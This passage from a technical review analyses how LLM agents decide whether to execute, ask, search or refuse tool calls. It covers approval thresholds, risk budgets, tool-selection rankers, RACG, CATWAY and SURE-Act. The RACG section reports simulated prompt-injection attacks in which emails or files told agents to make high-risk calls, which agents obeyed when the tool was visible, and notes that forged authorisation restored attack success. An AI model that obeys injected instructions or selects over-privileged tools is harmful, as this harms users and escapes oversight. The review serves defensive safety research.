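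Still, a reviewer this inattentive would change CASEL's choices. With γ = 0.864 instead of 0.04, seeking approval for the bank transfer has an expected loss of 0.209, compared with 0.180 for running it directly. Approval would be worthwhile for a call with L = 0.9 only if its chance of error exceeded about 44%. Deleting the customer records would be worth 9.5 − 17.3 − 1 = −8.8, so the agent should archive them instead.

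The testers also became less attentive as requests accumulated, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. CASEL's formula treats γ as a constant, but if reviewers miss more errors as they get more requests, each unnecessary request makes later reviews less effective. CASEL's 31% saving could then reduce harm as well as interruptions, an effect the simulation could not capture.

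An approval can also go out of date if the call's effect changes before it runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent". For example, a user may approve deleting every account that matches a search, and new accounts may match before the deletion runs. The paper proposes a dry run to establish the effect. CASEL's signal for outdated information is meant for such problems, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

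### Limits on harm per call and per task

Zhang and colleagues also used the finite-sample rule to certify a limit on the average harm from calls that CASEL ran directly. With 40,000 past calls, the rule certified CASEL unchanged at limits of 0.015 and above. At 0.014, the lowest limit the rule allowed, CASEL had to reduce the share of calls it ran directly from 69.1% to 62.3%, which increased its computation by 14%.

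The true average harm never exceeded the limit, but at 0.0035 it was only a quarter of the 0.014 that the rule certified. With 160,000 past calls, the rule could certify 0.009 while keeping a similar share of direct calls. A developer who wants the guarantee therefore needs either extra checks or a great deal of data.

A per-call limit does not cap the harm in a whole task, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a risk budget. Each call that ran directly added its estimated pL to the trajectory's total, and the agent had to check any call that would take the total above 0.08. With the budget, the share of harmful trajectories rose from 7.02% to 11.82% for the same amount of compute.

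Suppose every call in a trajectory has an expected loss of 0.01. After eight calls the risk budget is used up, so the agent has to check the remaining twelve. Checking one of them prevents only 0.0058 in expected harm but uses computing worth 0.02. The ninth call is no more dangerous than the first, and the risk already taken doesn't affect whether a check is worthwhile. If total computing is fixed, checking harmless late calls also leaves less for checking dangerous ones.

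The budget did not reliably cap harm either. It can do so only if the amount deducted for each call is at least the call's true expected harm. A calibrated estimate is right on average but often too low for individual calls, and here it was too low for 54% of the calls that ran directly. Harm from the calls that ran directly exceeded a budget of 0.04 by 10% and a budget of 0.08 by 2%. The budget also did not count harm from errors that got past the checks, which was about half of all harm.

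A limit on the whole task makes more sense when harm comes from a combination of calls. An agent may read a private certificate, copy part of it into a note and email the note to an outsider. Only the last call leaks anything, and it looks harmless without the first two. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts harm per episode, meaning one complete run of the agent. An episode with one leak in 20 calls counts as harmful, even though its error rate per call is 5%.

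Their method does not spend a budget as the agent works. It replays n logged episodes with different cut-offs on a risk score and picks the most permissive cut-off for which

(1 + harmful episodes)/(n + 1) ≤ the limit.

With 492 episodes and a 5% limit, it can allow up to 23 harmful episodes. It needs much less data than the rule Zhang and colleagues used, but it guarantees the limit only on average over repeated samples, so a particular deployment can exceed 5%.

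On recorded runs of two 14-billion-parameter models under attack, average harm stayed within every limit that Yu and colleagues report. A gate calibrated on the rate of harmful steps did much worse. In three of four cases, as many episodes were harmful as with no gate. But at strict limits, the gates that protected whole episodes stopped nearly all of them.

Some evidence also supports a budget that shrinks during the task. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that samples several possible outcomes of each step, averages the worst ones and blocks the step if the result exceeds what remains of the budget. In one set of tests with GPT-4o, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.5% with no defence to 3.9%, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks. Attacks succeeded far more often when the budget was removed, but this also removed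 the only means of blocking a step, so the experiment doesn't show whether a budget shared across steps works better than a separate limit for each one.

Earlier steps can justify stricter checks on the next one if they reveal something about it. Claude Code's auto mode stops and turns to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks suggest that the agent has misunderstood the task or that an attacker has taken control of it, and either would raise p for the agent's next proposed action.

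## Ranking tools and deciding how many to provide

A gate examines a call after the agent proposes it, but a developer can also act earlier by limiting which tools the agent sees. Usually a program called a retriever scores tools for relevance to the request and passes the top few to the agent. The scores rank the tools, but they don't determine how many the agent should receive, or whether a slightly less relevant tool would do the job at much lower cost or risk.

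### What relevance scores leave open

Long lists of tools use many tokens and make it harder for an agent to pick the right one. In one case cited in *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a request. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose from short lists drawn from 370 functions. They compared fixed lists of five tools with adaptive lists, which averaged 2.2 tools. A small learned policy set the length of each adaptive list based on the request. When the right tool was listed, Claude picked it 93.1% of the time from the adaptive lists and 87.1% from the lists of five. But the right tool was on only 76.9% of the adaptive lists, compared with 84.2% of the lists of five. Overall, the lists of five did slightly better, with Claude choosing the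 right tool for 73.3% of requests against 71.7%.

The experiment forced Claude to choose a tool even when the right one was missing. If Claude could always abstain in those cases, it would make a wrong call on 5.3% of requests with the adaptive lists and 10.9% with the lists of five. The adaptive lists would then have higher expected utility if L exceeded about 0.3u. The best list length therefore depends on how harmful a wrong call is and how reliably the agent abstains when the right tool is missing, which relevance scores don't measure.

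*MagicSelector* (2026) varies the length of the list by cutting it where relevance drops or where neighbouring tools stop resembling each other. This method still doesn't account for what each tool costs. Most retrievers also score each tool separately, although a task may need several that work together. In an example from *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026), the top four results are three flight tools and a hotel tool, so two parts of the request have no tool.

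### How CAM-DF decides where to stop

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, put a price on each tool. Their method, CAM-DF (cost-aware marginal decision-focused stopping), takes an existing ranking and decides how far down the list to go before any tool runs. The payoff from a set of tools is

S − λ × (total cost of the tools).

S is 1 if the set contains every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise. The weight λ converts a unit of cost into a share of the value of a completed task. Including an unnecessary tool only adds cost, while leaving out a required one loses the task's entire value.

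Suppose a customer wants to return an item, and the agent needs the tools ranked first and third out of four. Each tool costs 1 and λ is 0.12. At each point in the list, CAM-DF's training compares the payoff from stopping with the best payoff available further down:

| Tools provided so far | Payoff from stopping | Best payoff from continuing | Right choice | Payoff lost by the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
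| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | Continue | 0.64 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.64 | Continue | 0.76 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.64 | Continue | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.52 | Stop | 0.12 |

A rule based only on the next tool's effect would provide no tools, because the first tool on its own lowers the payoff from 0 to −0.12.

The tools a real request requires aren't known in advance, so Feng and colleagues train a logistic regression on past tasks whose required tools are known. Its inputs include the tools' scores and costs and the number of tools already provided, and it predicts whether to stop adding more. They weight each mistake during training by the payoff it loses, so in the example, stopping after two tools counts about seven times as much as adding an unnecessary fourth.

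These weights can make continuing the better choice even when stopping is usually right. Suppose that in 75% of similar cases the list is already complete, so continuing would lose 0.12. In the other 25%, the next tool is the last one required, so stopping would lose 0.88. Continuing loses 0.09 on average and stopping loses 0.22, so the system should continue. This is the same reasoning as Elkan's threshold, and Feng and colleagues prove that a classifier with the lowest possible weighted error chooses the option with the lower average loss.

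### When the higher-scored tool is the worse choice

Feng and colleagues also prove that scores alone are not always enough to select the right set when tools differ in cost. Their example has two tools and a penalty of 0.3 per unit of cost. It assumes that the tools' values add up, as they would if each tool handled a separate part of the request.

| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.8 | 0.5 |
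| Cost | 4 | 1 |
| Surplus (value − 0.3 × cost) | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Value per unit of cost | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The best set is the second tool alone, with a payoff of 0.2. A rule based only on scores has to include the first tool whenever it includes the second, so its only options are both tools (−0.2), the first alone (−0.4) or neither (0). Dividing value by cost gives the right answer, because only the second tool's ratio is above the price of 0.3.

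The example also fits the basic threshold. If a tool's value is the chance that the request needs it, p is the chance that the request doesn't. Providing an unnecessary tool loses L = λc, where c is the tool's cost, and providing a necessary one gains u = 1 − λc. The threshold u/(u + L) is then 1 − λc. For the second tool, the threshold is 0.7 and p is only 0.5, so the agent should receive it. For the first tool, λc is 1.2, which exceeds the 1 it could gain, so the agent should not receive it even if the request is certain to need it.

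CAM-DF can't select the second tool alone either, because it takes tools in order of score. Its best option here is to provide neither. Feng and colleagues tried reordering tools by score per unit of cost in their main benchmark. At a price of 0.12, this changed the selected tools in about two-thirds of test tasks but brought no significant gain. The original order did significantly better with the highest price and the widest spread of costs in that comparison.

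### Where a simpler rule does as well

Feng and colleagues replayed 1,343 benchmark tasks from five domains. The table gives the average payoff at λ = 0.12 with unequal tool costs. Of the two simpler rules, one provides the same number of tools every time, and the other provides every tool whose score per unit of cost is above a tuned threshold. The last column is the payoff from the best stopping point in hindsight.

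| Domain | Tasks | Fixed number | Score-per-cost threshold | CAM-DF | Best stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 67 | 0.219 | 0.293 | 0.331 | 0.450 |
| MCP-Atlas | 495 | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.226 | 0.337 |
| WorkBench | 639 | 0.593 | 0.644 | 0.660 | 0.772 |
| Telecom | 114 | −0.006 | −0.066 | −0.001 | 0.154 |
| Airline | 28 | 0.484 | 0.507 | 0.483 | 0.727 |

The MCP-Atlas scores include partial credit for providing some of the required tools, and the CAM-DF result there comes from a smaller version of the method. CAM-DF had the highest average in every domain except Airline, which has too few tasks for a reliable comparison. In Telecom, though, CAM-DF scored slightly below 0, which is what providing no tools would have scored.

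The score-per-cost threshold was competitive with CAM-DF. In Retail, CAM-DF was significantly better in only five of 25 combinations of price and cost spread, all with λ at 0.16 or above. When costs varied most and the price was lower, the threshold was slightly but not significantly better. The threshold was significantly better in Telecom when all tools cost the same, and in MCP-Atlas at λ = 0.20. With partial credit, it can be better to skip an expensive tool in the middle of the list, which CAM-DF cannot do.

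CAM-DF also needs accurate records of which tools past tasks required. When Feng and colleagues randomly changed 5% of these labels, its Retail payoff fell from 0.331 to 0.269, just below the threshold's 0.276. A company without audited records would probably do better to start with the threshold.

In a live test on the 67 Retail tasks, CAM-DF provided an average of 4.4 of the seven tools for looking up information, a cut of 37%. The agent completed 45 tasks with CAM-DF and 39 with all seven tools. When a different model played the customer, the agent completed 42 with CAM-DF and 44 with all seven. Neither difference was significant. In the first version of the test, leaving out one required tool had a much larger effect, reducing the number of completed tasks from 45 with exactly the required tools to 16.

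The 37% cut is in the number of tools the agent could see. The agent made about as many calls as before, 7.0 per task compared with 6.8. The tools that change orders also remained available throughout, so the test doesn't show that CAM-DF makes an agent safer.

The payoffs also depend heavily on λ, which scales the penalty for providing each tool. At λ = 0.12, each tool subtracts an average of 12% of the task's value, and providing all seven Retail tools scores only 0.16. At λ = 0.01, providing all seven would score 0.93, leaving little to gain from a shorter list. Feng and colleagues chose the penalties for the Retail tools themselves, and their live test showed no clear sign that extra lookup tools reduce success. A high λ therefore needs some other justification, such as fees, delays or privacy.

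### Subtracting risk from relevance

A developer could count a tool's risk as part of its cost. Li and colleagues instead build risk into the ranking, with a reranker that scores each tool as

relevance − λ × risk.

Here λ is the weight on risk. One small neural network estimates relevance from the request and the tool's description, and another estimates risk from the description alone. Both estimates lie between 0 and 1.

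To train the second network, Li and colleagues labelled 6,108 tools from two benchmarks on a scale from 1 (read-only and harmless) to 5 (capable of large-scale harm). They had three AI systems rate each tool, then reviewed cases where the ratings differed by two levels or more. A human auditor independently rated 150 of the tools and gave the same level for 60% of them. About 62% of all the tools have level 1, so a rater who gave every tool that level would match the labels about as often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.36. In most of the larger disagreements, the tool's description was vague about access to personal, financial or health data, and the auditor assumed a higher risk.

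Simpler categories may be more reliable. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, studied agents that choose more powerful tools than a task needs. They sorted tools into three categories: read, write and administer. An independent rater agreed with their classification for 82% of 150 tools, with a kappa of 0.70.

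Li and colleagues tested weights from 0 to 0.2 on UltraTool, a benchmark with 2,032 tools. Risky exposure is the share of the top five tools with a level of 3 or more. Ranking quality (NDCG) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant tools are nearer the top.

| Weight on risk (λ) | Risky exposure | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.558 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.526 |

The average list therefore went from 0.94 risky tools to 0.5, with a 6% fall in ranking quality. The loss falls mainly on requests that need a risky tool. The share of those requests that got a list including a risky tool they needed fell from 66% without the penalty to 51% with λ at 0.1. An optional filter that allows at most one risky tool per list reduced that share to 40%.

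Among requests that needed a risky tool, the penalty left about 15 more per 100 without one. It removed only about six risky tools per 100 requests that didn't need one, because few had appeared for those requests before the penalty.

### Comparing the subtractive score with expected utility

A subtractive score, unlike a product of usefulness and safety, can fall below zero when the risk is large enough. It equals expected utility, (1 − p)u − pL, when relevance is (1 − p)u, risk is L and λ is p. With λ = p = 0.05, deleting the old customer records scores 9.5 − 20 = −10.5 and archiving them scores 7.6 − 0.5 = 7.1.

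But this makes λ the same chance of error for every call. If careful checking reduces the chance of a wrong deletion to 0.0001, deleting becomes the better choice, yet it still scores about −10 when λ is 0.05.

The reranker's risk estimate has the same weakness, because it depends on neither the request nor the chance of error. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that estimating risk for each request would require labels for pairs of requests and tools. They present the reranker as an addition to later checks such as user confirmation.

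The five levels also compress differences in harm. Under the paper's definitions, archiving would probably be level 2 and deletion level 4, and training converts these levels to risks of 0.25 and 0.75. Deletion then counts as three times as risky as archiving, although its loss is 40 times as large. With λ = 0.1, deletion ranks above archiving whenever its relevance is more than 0.05 higher.

The agent always receives the top five tools, even if some have negative scores. The optional filter also adds rejected tools back if too few pass, though this never happened in the tests. Dropping every tool with a negative score wouldn't be a reliable fix, because training rewards the relevance network only for ranking relevant tools above irrelevant ones. A score of zero therefore doesn't mark the point where a tool stops being worth providing.

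Providing a tool is also less dangerous than running it. Here p is the chance that the agent will make a wrong call because the tool is available. If that chance is one in 1,000 for the deletion tool, the expected loss is 0.4. With a benefit of 10 from each correct deletion, the tool is worth providing if more than 4% of similar requests need it. The chance of a wrong call can vary as much as the need for the tool. An agent that summarises emails from strangers is more likely to read an attacker's instructions than one that tidies the company's own files.

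### Requiring authorisation as well

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* deals with such attacks by hiding risky tools until the agent has both a need and permission to use them. Its method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), works from a written description of each tool that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. At every step, RACG does the following:

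1. It searches for sequences of tools that lead from the current situation to the goal.
2. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk penalty (1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk one).
3. It shows the agent only the tools for the next step, and hides any risky tool that lacks authorisation.
4. If this leaves nothing to show, it offers a tool that can obtain the authorisation. If no trusted tool can, it provides no risky tool and asks for outside help.

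When asked to reply to a colleague's email, the agent can't see the sending tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. It never sees the tool when asked to summarise the email.

The path cost leaves out u, which makes no difference when every path reaches the same goal. Each high-risk step adds 4λ to the cost, so with λ = 2, RACG will take up to eight extra steps to avoid a high-risk one. Like the reranker's risk score, the penalty doesn't account for the chance of error.

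The authorisation requirement is separate from the path cost, so no saving in steps can override it. In tests on 182 tasks, RACG showed no unauthorised risky tools at any value of λ. But a low λ made it less useful. At λ = 0.5, it chose short, risky routes that its own gate then blocked, and it failed half of the tasks that needed an authorised risky action. At λ = 2, it completed every task.

The paper also reports 240 simulated attacks in which an email or file told the agent to make a high-risk call. The simulated agent obeyed whenever it could see the tool for that call. Attacks always succeeded when the agent received the ten tools that best matched the request's keywords. They succeeded 25% of the time when it received only the tools for the next step, selected without regard to risk, and never with RACG. Tests with seven real language models gave the same 25% and 0% success rates.

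These figures mostly follow from the test's design. An agent can't call a tool the system has withheld, and a quarter of the test tasks contained a risky shortcut that exposed the target. When attackers could forge the authorisation, their success rate with RACG returned to 25%. The benchmark is synthetic, and the method depends on people describing and labelling every tool correctly.

An authorised call can still be wrong. If the user approves deleting the old customer records, RACG will show the deletion tool even if the agent has misunderstood "old". The 5% chance of a wrong deletion remains, so the call itself still needs to be checked.

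### Giving stopping its own score

RACG can withhold every risky tool, but it can't assess whether another step is worth taking. In *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent score stopping alongside its other options, which are responding, retrieving information, calling a tool and verifying its work. At each step, the agent takes the option with the highest expected gain after penalties for cost, uncertainty and repetition.

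Liu and colleagues describe this design as heuristic. A language model estimates the gain and the uncertainty, and they don't treat either estimate as a calibrated probability. Uncertainty also has its own penalty instead of being multiplied by L, so the same level of uncertainty gets the same penalty before a search as before a deletion.

The evaluation used one retrieval tool and 200 questions that require several pieces of evidence. It compared the method with ReAct, a common approach in which the model decides freely when to search and when to answer. F1 measures how closely an answer matches the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

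| Method | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.266 | 547 |
| Utility-guided | 0.236 | 1,294 |
| Utility-guided, with a penalty for searches similar in meaning | 0.237 | 1,157 |
| Utility-guided, without control over stopping | 0.262 | 2,717 |

Controlling when the agent stopped roughly halved the method's token use but also reduced accuracy. ReAct was more accurate than every version of the method and used less than half as many tokens. The weakness is probably in the estimates that go into the score. Estimated gain correlated with F1 at only 0.15 and uncertainty at 0.01, so the agent had little basis for judging whether another step would help.

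## Choosing between executing, asking, searching and refusing

An agent that is unsure about a tool call can often search for a missing fact or ask the user a question before it decides. Asking differs from deferring because the agent still makes the decision itself. Neither searching nor asking completes any of the task, so they are worth the time only if they might improve the decision.

### What an answer is worth

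The value of information is the expected utility of the agent's best option after it gets an answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of its best option now. A question is worth asking if this value exceeds the utility lost by asking it.

When the agent is 95% sure what "old" means, its best option without asking is to archive the customer records, which is worth 7.1. If the user's answer settled the meaning, the agent could delete the right records and gain 10, so the answer is worth 2.9. Without an archiving tool, the agent's best option would be to do nothing, which is worth 0, so the same answer would be worth 10.

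An answer that can't change the decision is worth nothing, however much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a search would show whether the chance of a wrong deletion is 4% or 6%. The agent should archive the records in either case, so it should skip the search.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned this definition into a procedure for language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the likely answers and how each would change those probabilities. The agent then asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or acts if no question is worth that burden.

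One test was a guessing game in which naming the right animal was worth 1 and the right disease 10. A question that raises the chance of a correct guess from 80% to 90% is therefore worth 0.1 for the animal and 1 for the disease. An agent that stops asking at a fixed confidence level can't account for this difference. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the procedure scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. Across four kinds of task and a range of penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

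Acting can also produce information, because the user may correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the expected correction in the value of acting. When users could easily correct an answer, its method, REVOIR, often assigned no benefit to asking first. That reasoning wouldn't justify a permanent deletion without asking, because the correction would come too late.

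In household planning tasks where corrections weren't available, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

Both methods evaluate only the next question, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the agent can't archive, and is 95% sure what "old" means and 95% sure which database the user has in mind. Settling just one doubt leaves a 5% chance of error, which is still too high for a deletion, so neither question seems worth asking, even though settling both doubts would be worth 10.

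### How one threshold becomes two

Sometimes an answer can only confirm a call or stop it. Suppose the agent knows what "old" means but not whether the company still needs the records. A colleague can tell it, at a cost of c. If p is the chance that the company still needs them, the options have these expected utilities:

- Deleting now: (1 − p)u − pL
- Asking first, then deleting only if the company doesn't need the records: (1 − p)u − c
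- Leaving the records alone: 0

Deleting now is better than asking when pL is less than c. Asking is better than leaving the records alone when (1 − p)u is more than c. The agent should therefore

- act if p is below c/L,
- ask if p is between c/L and 1 − c/u, and
- abstain if p is above 1 − c/u.

With u = 10, L = 400 and c = 1, the two thresholds are 0.25% and 90%. If the agent couldn't ask, it would delete the records when the risk was below 2.4% and abstain when it was higher. Asking replaces most of the deletions and most of the abstentions.

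As the penalty for asking, c, increases, the two thresholds move closer together. They meet at the original threshold, u/(u + L), when c reaches uL/(u + L), about 9.8 here. Above that value, asking is never worthwhile.

Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, formulated a general version called the three-way decision rule. Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, derive its thresholds for investment. Let E, A and R be the losses from executing, asking and refusing, with the subscript r if the call is right and w if it is wrong. The agent executes if the probability that the call is right exceeds

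α = (E_w − A_w) / [(E_w − A_w) + (A_r − E_r)],

and refuses if that probability is at most

β = (A_w − R_w) / [(A_w − R_w) + (R_r − A_r)].

Between β and α, the agent asks. Yao calls this middle option deferment, meaning that the decision-maker postpones the decision rather than handing it to someone else. The middle region exists only if α is greater than β. Otherwise a single threshold separates executing from refusing.

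In the investment version, a company can drill for oil, walk away or pay for more analysis, such as a seismic survey. Liu, Yao and Li calculate both thresholds for eight types of oilfield with different costs and revenues. With a 35% chance of oil, the company would drill in two types, analyse three further and walk away from three under their thresholds.

### CATWAY's loss matrix

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the three-way rule to a gate that checks an instruction before a robot carries it out. The instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. For example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the robot has three types of bolt. The robot can execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse, which here means abstaining.

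The gate uses a loss matrix, a table that gives the loss from each action under each condition:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers state preferences and don't come from measured harm. One unit is the loss from an unnecessary question about a clear instruction.

Suppose the instruction must be either clear or unsafe, and π is the probability that it is clear. Executing has an expected loss of 20(1 − π), asking π + 2(1 − π), and refusing 4π. Two comparisons give the thresholds:

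- Executing is better than asking when 18(1 − π) < π, so the robot executes if π is above 18/19, or about 95%.
- Refusing is better than asking when 3π < 2(1 − π), so the robot refuses if π is below 2/5, or 40%.

The robot asks when its confidence is between 40% and 95%. If it couldn't ask, it would execute above 83%, because the basic rule with u = 4 and L = 20 allows a risk of up to 4/24.

The thresholds differ for other kinds of doubt. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot executes when the probability that it is clear is above 5/6 and otherwise asks. It never refuses, because asking can resolve the ambiguity and has a lower loss than refusing in both cases.

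With all four conditions possible, the robot executes when

P(clear) > 5 P(ambiguous) + 2 P(infeasible) + 18 P(unsafe).

Suppose the probabilities are 90% clear, 5% ambiguous, 2% infeasible and 3% unsafe. The right-hand side is 0.83, so the robot executes. If one percentage point moves from clear to unsafe, the right-hand side rises to 1.01 and the robot asks instead.

Raising the loss from executing an unsafe instruction makes the robot ask more often but never refuse more often, because that loss doesn't affect the choice between asking and refusing.

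The losses for asking should also reflect the value of information. Derner shows that each one should equal the loss from the question itself plus the expected loss from the decision that follows. The 2 for unsafe instructions fits if the question adds a loss of 1 and the robot executes one in 20 unsafe instructions when the person insists (1 + 20/20). But the 0 for ambiguous instructions leaves out the time that even a useful question takes. Raising it to 1 would lower the execution threshold between clear and ambiguous instructions from 5/6 to 4/5.

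### From ten sampled answers to a probability

The loss matrix is useful only if the robot has reasonable probabilities for the four conditions. CATWAY obtains them in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene, the robot's abilities and the safety rules. It then classifies the instruction as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It does this ten times with random sampling, so the answers can differ.
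2. In one further answer, the model rates the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1.
3. A logistic regression combines the ten votes with the three ratings and outputs a probability for each condition. Derner fitted it to 432 labelled household instructions.
4. The gate chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If it asks, it repeats the process with the person's reply and then either executes or refuses.

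The ratings are necessary because the ten votes rarely disagree. Depending on the model, they were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the household instructions used for fitting. A gate that used only the votes would give every instruction unanimously voted "clear" the same probability, so it would either execute all of them or ask about all of them. The predictor that gave every tool call the same chance of being right had a similar problem.

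A formula for converting votes into probabilities shows how abruptly this choice can change. It adds a small number ν to the count for each condition, so that a condition with no votes still has some probability. After ten votes for "clear", the probability of clear is (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν), and each other condition has probability ν/(10 + 4ν). The robot executes only if

10 + ν > (5 + 2 + 18)ν,

which means ν must be below 5/12. At that value, a unanimous vote counts as an 89% chance that the instruction is clear.

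Derner tested three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. Without reasoning, Haiku and Gemma had fitted ν values above 5/12, so a gate using only their votes never executed a clear instruction.

That caution was defensible for Gemma in the household test, where 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In new settings, all 42 such votes were right, so every question about them was unnecessary. The average loss there was 0.271, but it would have been 0.039 if the fitted ν had been one step lower on Derner's grid of values.

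The graded ratings let CATWAY treat two unanimous votes differently. In the new settings, it executed 89% to 100% of the instructions with unanimous "clear" votes, depending on the model.

### How much CATWAY reduced losses

Derner froze the gate after fitting it and tested it on three sets of instructions. The first had 441 new household instructions, and the second had 181 for a factory robot and a delivery robot. The third had 198 usable instructions for smart-home navigation, none of them unsafe, from TRUST-NAV, a benchmark by other researchers. The table gives the average loss per instruction across the six versions of the models.

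| Method | Model answers per decision | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to choose | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Same, with the loss matrix in the prompt | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Votes only | 10 | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| CATWAY-Lite | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |

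CATWAY's loss was significantly lower than that of the three single-answer methods in all 18 household comparisons, in nine of 18 with the new robots and in ten of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly higher. The instructions for the new robots were easier for all the methods, so the lower absolute losses there don't mean that the gate worked better.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six versions. But the simplest prompt executed only one across all six, so unsafe actions explain little of the difference in average loss. CATWAY also executed fewer of the clear, harmless household instructions, 72% compared with 92% for the simplest prompt.

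Part of CATWAY's advantage comes from its labelled examples, which the single-answer methods didn't have. Derner also fitted a gate adapted from KnowNo, the robot planner that asks for help, to the same examples. The gate's average loss was 0.053 with the new robots and 0.105 on TRUST-NAV, not significantly different from CATWAY's. It did worse on household instructions, with an average loss of 0.399.

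The average losses also leave out the computation each method uses. CATWAY needs eleven generations (separate model answers) per decision. CATWAY-Lite needs two, because it replaces the ten votes with one answer that states a probability for each condition. Compared with putting the loss matrix in the prompt, CATWAY-Lite reduced the average loss by 0.248 per household instruction with one extra generation. The full version reduced it by another 0.048 but needed nine more generations.

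Those nine generations are therefore worthwhile only if each is less than about half a percent as burdensome as an unnecessary question. Safety is the other reason to prefer the full version, but the evidence for it is thin. CATWAY-Lite executed two unsafe instructions in 852 cases, one of them after the person insisted, while CATWAY executed none, and the difference was not significant.

Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using only the fitting data, but had seen test results before defining the variants and the selection rule. The replies to the robot's questions were scripted, and no robot carried out any of the plans.

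An operator can change CATWAY's loss matrix without refitting the probabilities, which is a clear practical advantage. When Derner varied the loss for executing an unsafe instruction from 5 to 100, the average loss with the new robots stayed between 0.050 and 0.091.

### Measuring the alternatives in SURE-Act

CATWAY relies on a person to say in advance how bad each action would be. *Agents' Last Doubt* measures what happens after each action instead. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, introduce SURE-Act, a controller that chooses among four kinds of action:

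- asking the user,
- searching, which only reads information,
- acting reversibly, and
- committing to a change that nobody can undo.

A log of an agent's past work shows only the results of what it did. To find out what else could have happened, Liu and colleagues used ToolSandbox, a benchmark with simulated users and tools whose state the researchers could save and copy. They collected their data as follows:

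1. They saved the environment at a point where the agent had to decide what to do.
2. They made one copy for each kind of action allowed at that point.
3. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that kind of action for one turn, then let it finish the task on its own.
4. They recorded whether the task succeeded (s), the cost of the interaction (c) and whether a critical error occurred (r), meaning an irreversible action without the required authorisation.

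This gave them 3,115 outcomes at 1,036 decision points. They scored each outcome as

utility = s − λc − ηr,

with λ and η both set to 1. Averaged over outcomes, ηr corresponds to pL, where p is the chance of a critical error and L is η. A critical error therefore subtracts as much as a completed task adds, so L equals u.

A small language model learned to predict s, c and r from the last twelve turns and a proposed kind of action. The controller picks the kind of action with the highest predicted utility, and the original agent writes the question or tool call.

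Because the choice depends only on differences in utility between actions, Liu and colleagues also trained the model to rank the actions. If searching led to a utility of 0.7 and asking to 0.5, training penalised the model unless it scored searching at least 0.2 higher than asking. Adding this penalty raised the average utility of the chosen actions by 0.031 on saved decision points from tasks not used in training.

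Ranking has a weakness when severe harm is rare, because each action has only one recorded outcome. In the paper's example, one action is better than another by 0.1 in 89% of cases and worse by 0.9 in the other 11%. It is slightly worse on average, but the ranking term favours it because it is usually better.

### When interventions hurt

When SURE-Act proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it returns control to the original agent for the rest of the task. With this rule, it raised the average ToolSandbox score for Qwen3-8B by 0.034 on the tasks that Liu and colleagues used for development. On 89 new families of tasks, the gains were 0.058 for Qwen3-4B, 0.022 for Qwen3-8B and 0.025 for Qwen3-14B.

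Without the stopping rule, the controller overrode the agent at 93% of decision points in the development tasks, and the score fell by 0.071. On the new families, the fall was 0.191 for Qwen3-8B and 0.162 for Qwen3-4B. A separate test varied how many identical choices in a row returned control to the agent:

| Choices in a row | Decisions overridden, development tasks | Change in score | Decisions overridden, new families | Change in score |
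|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +0.038 | 10% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 19% | +0.036 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 31% | +0.035 | 32% | +0.004 |
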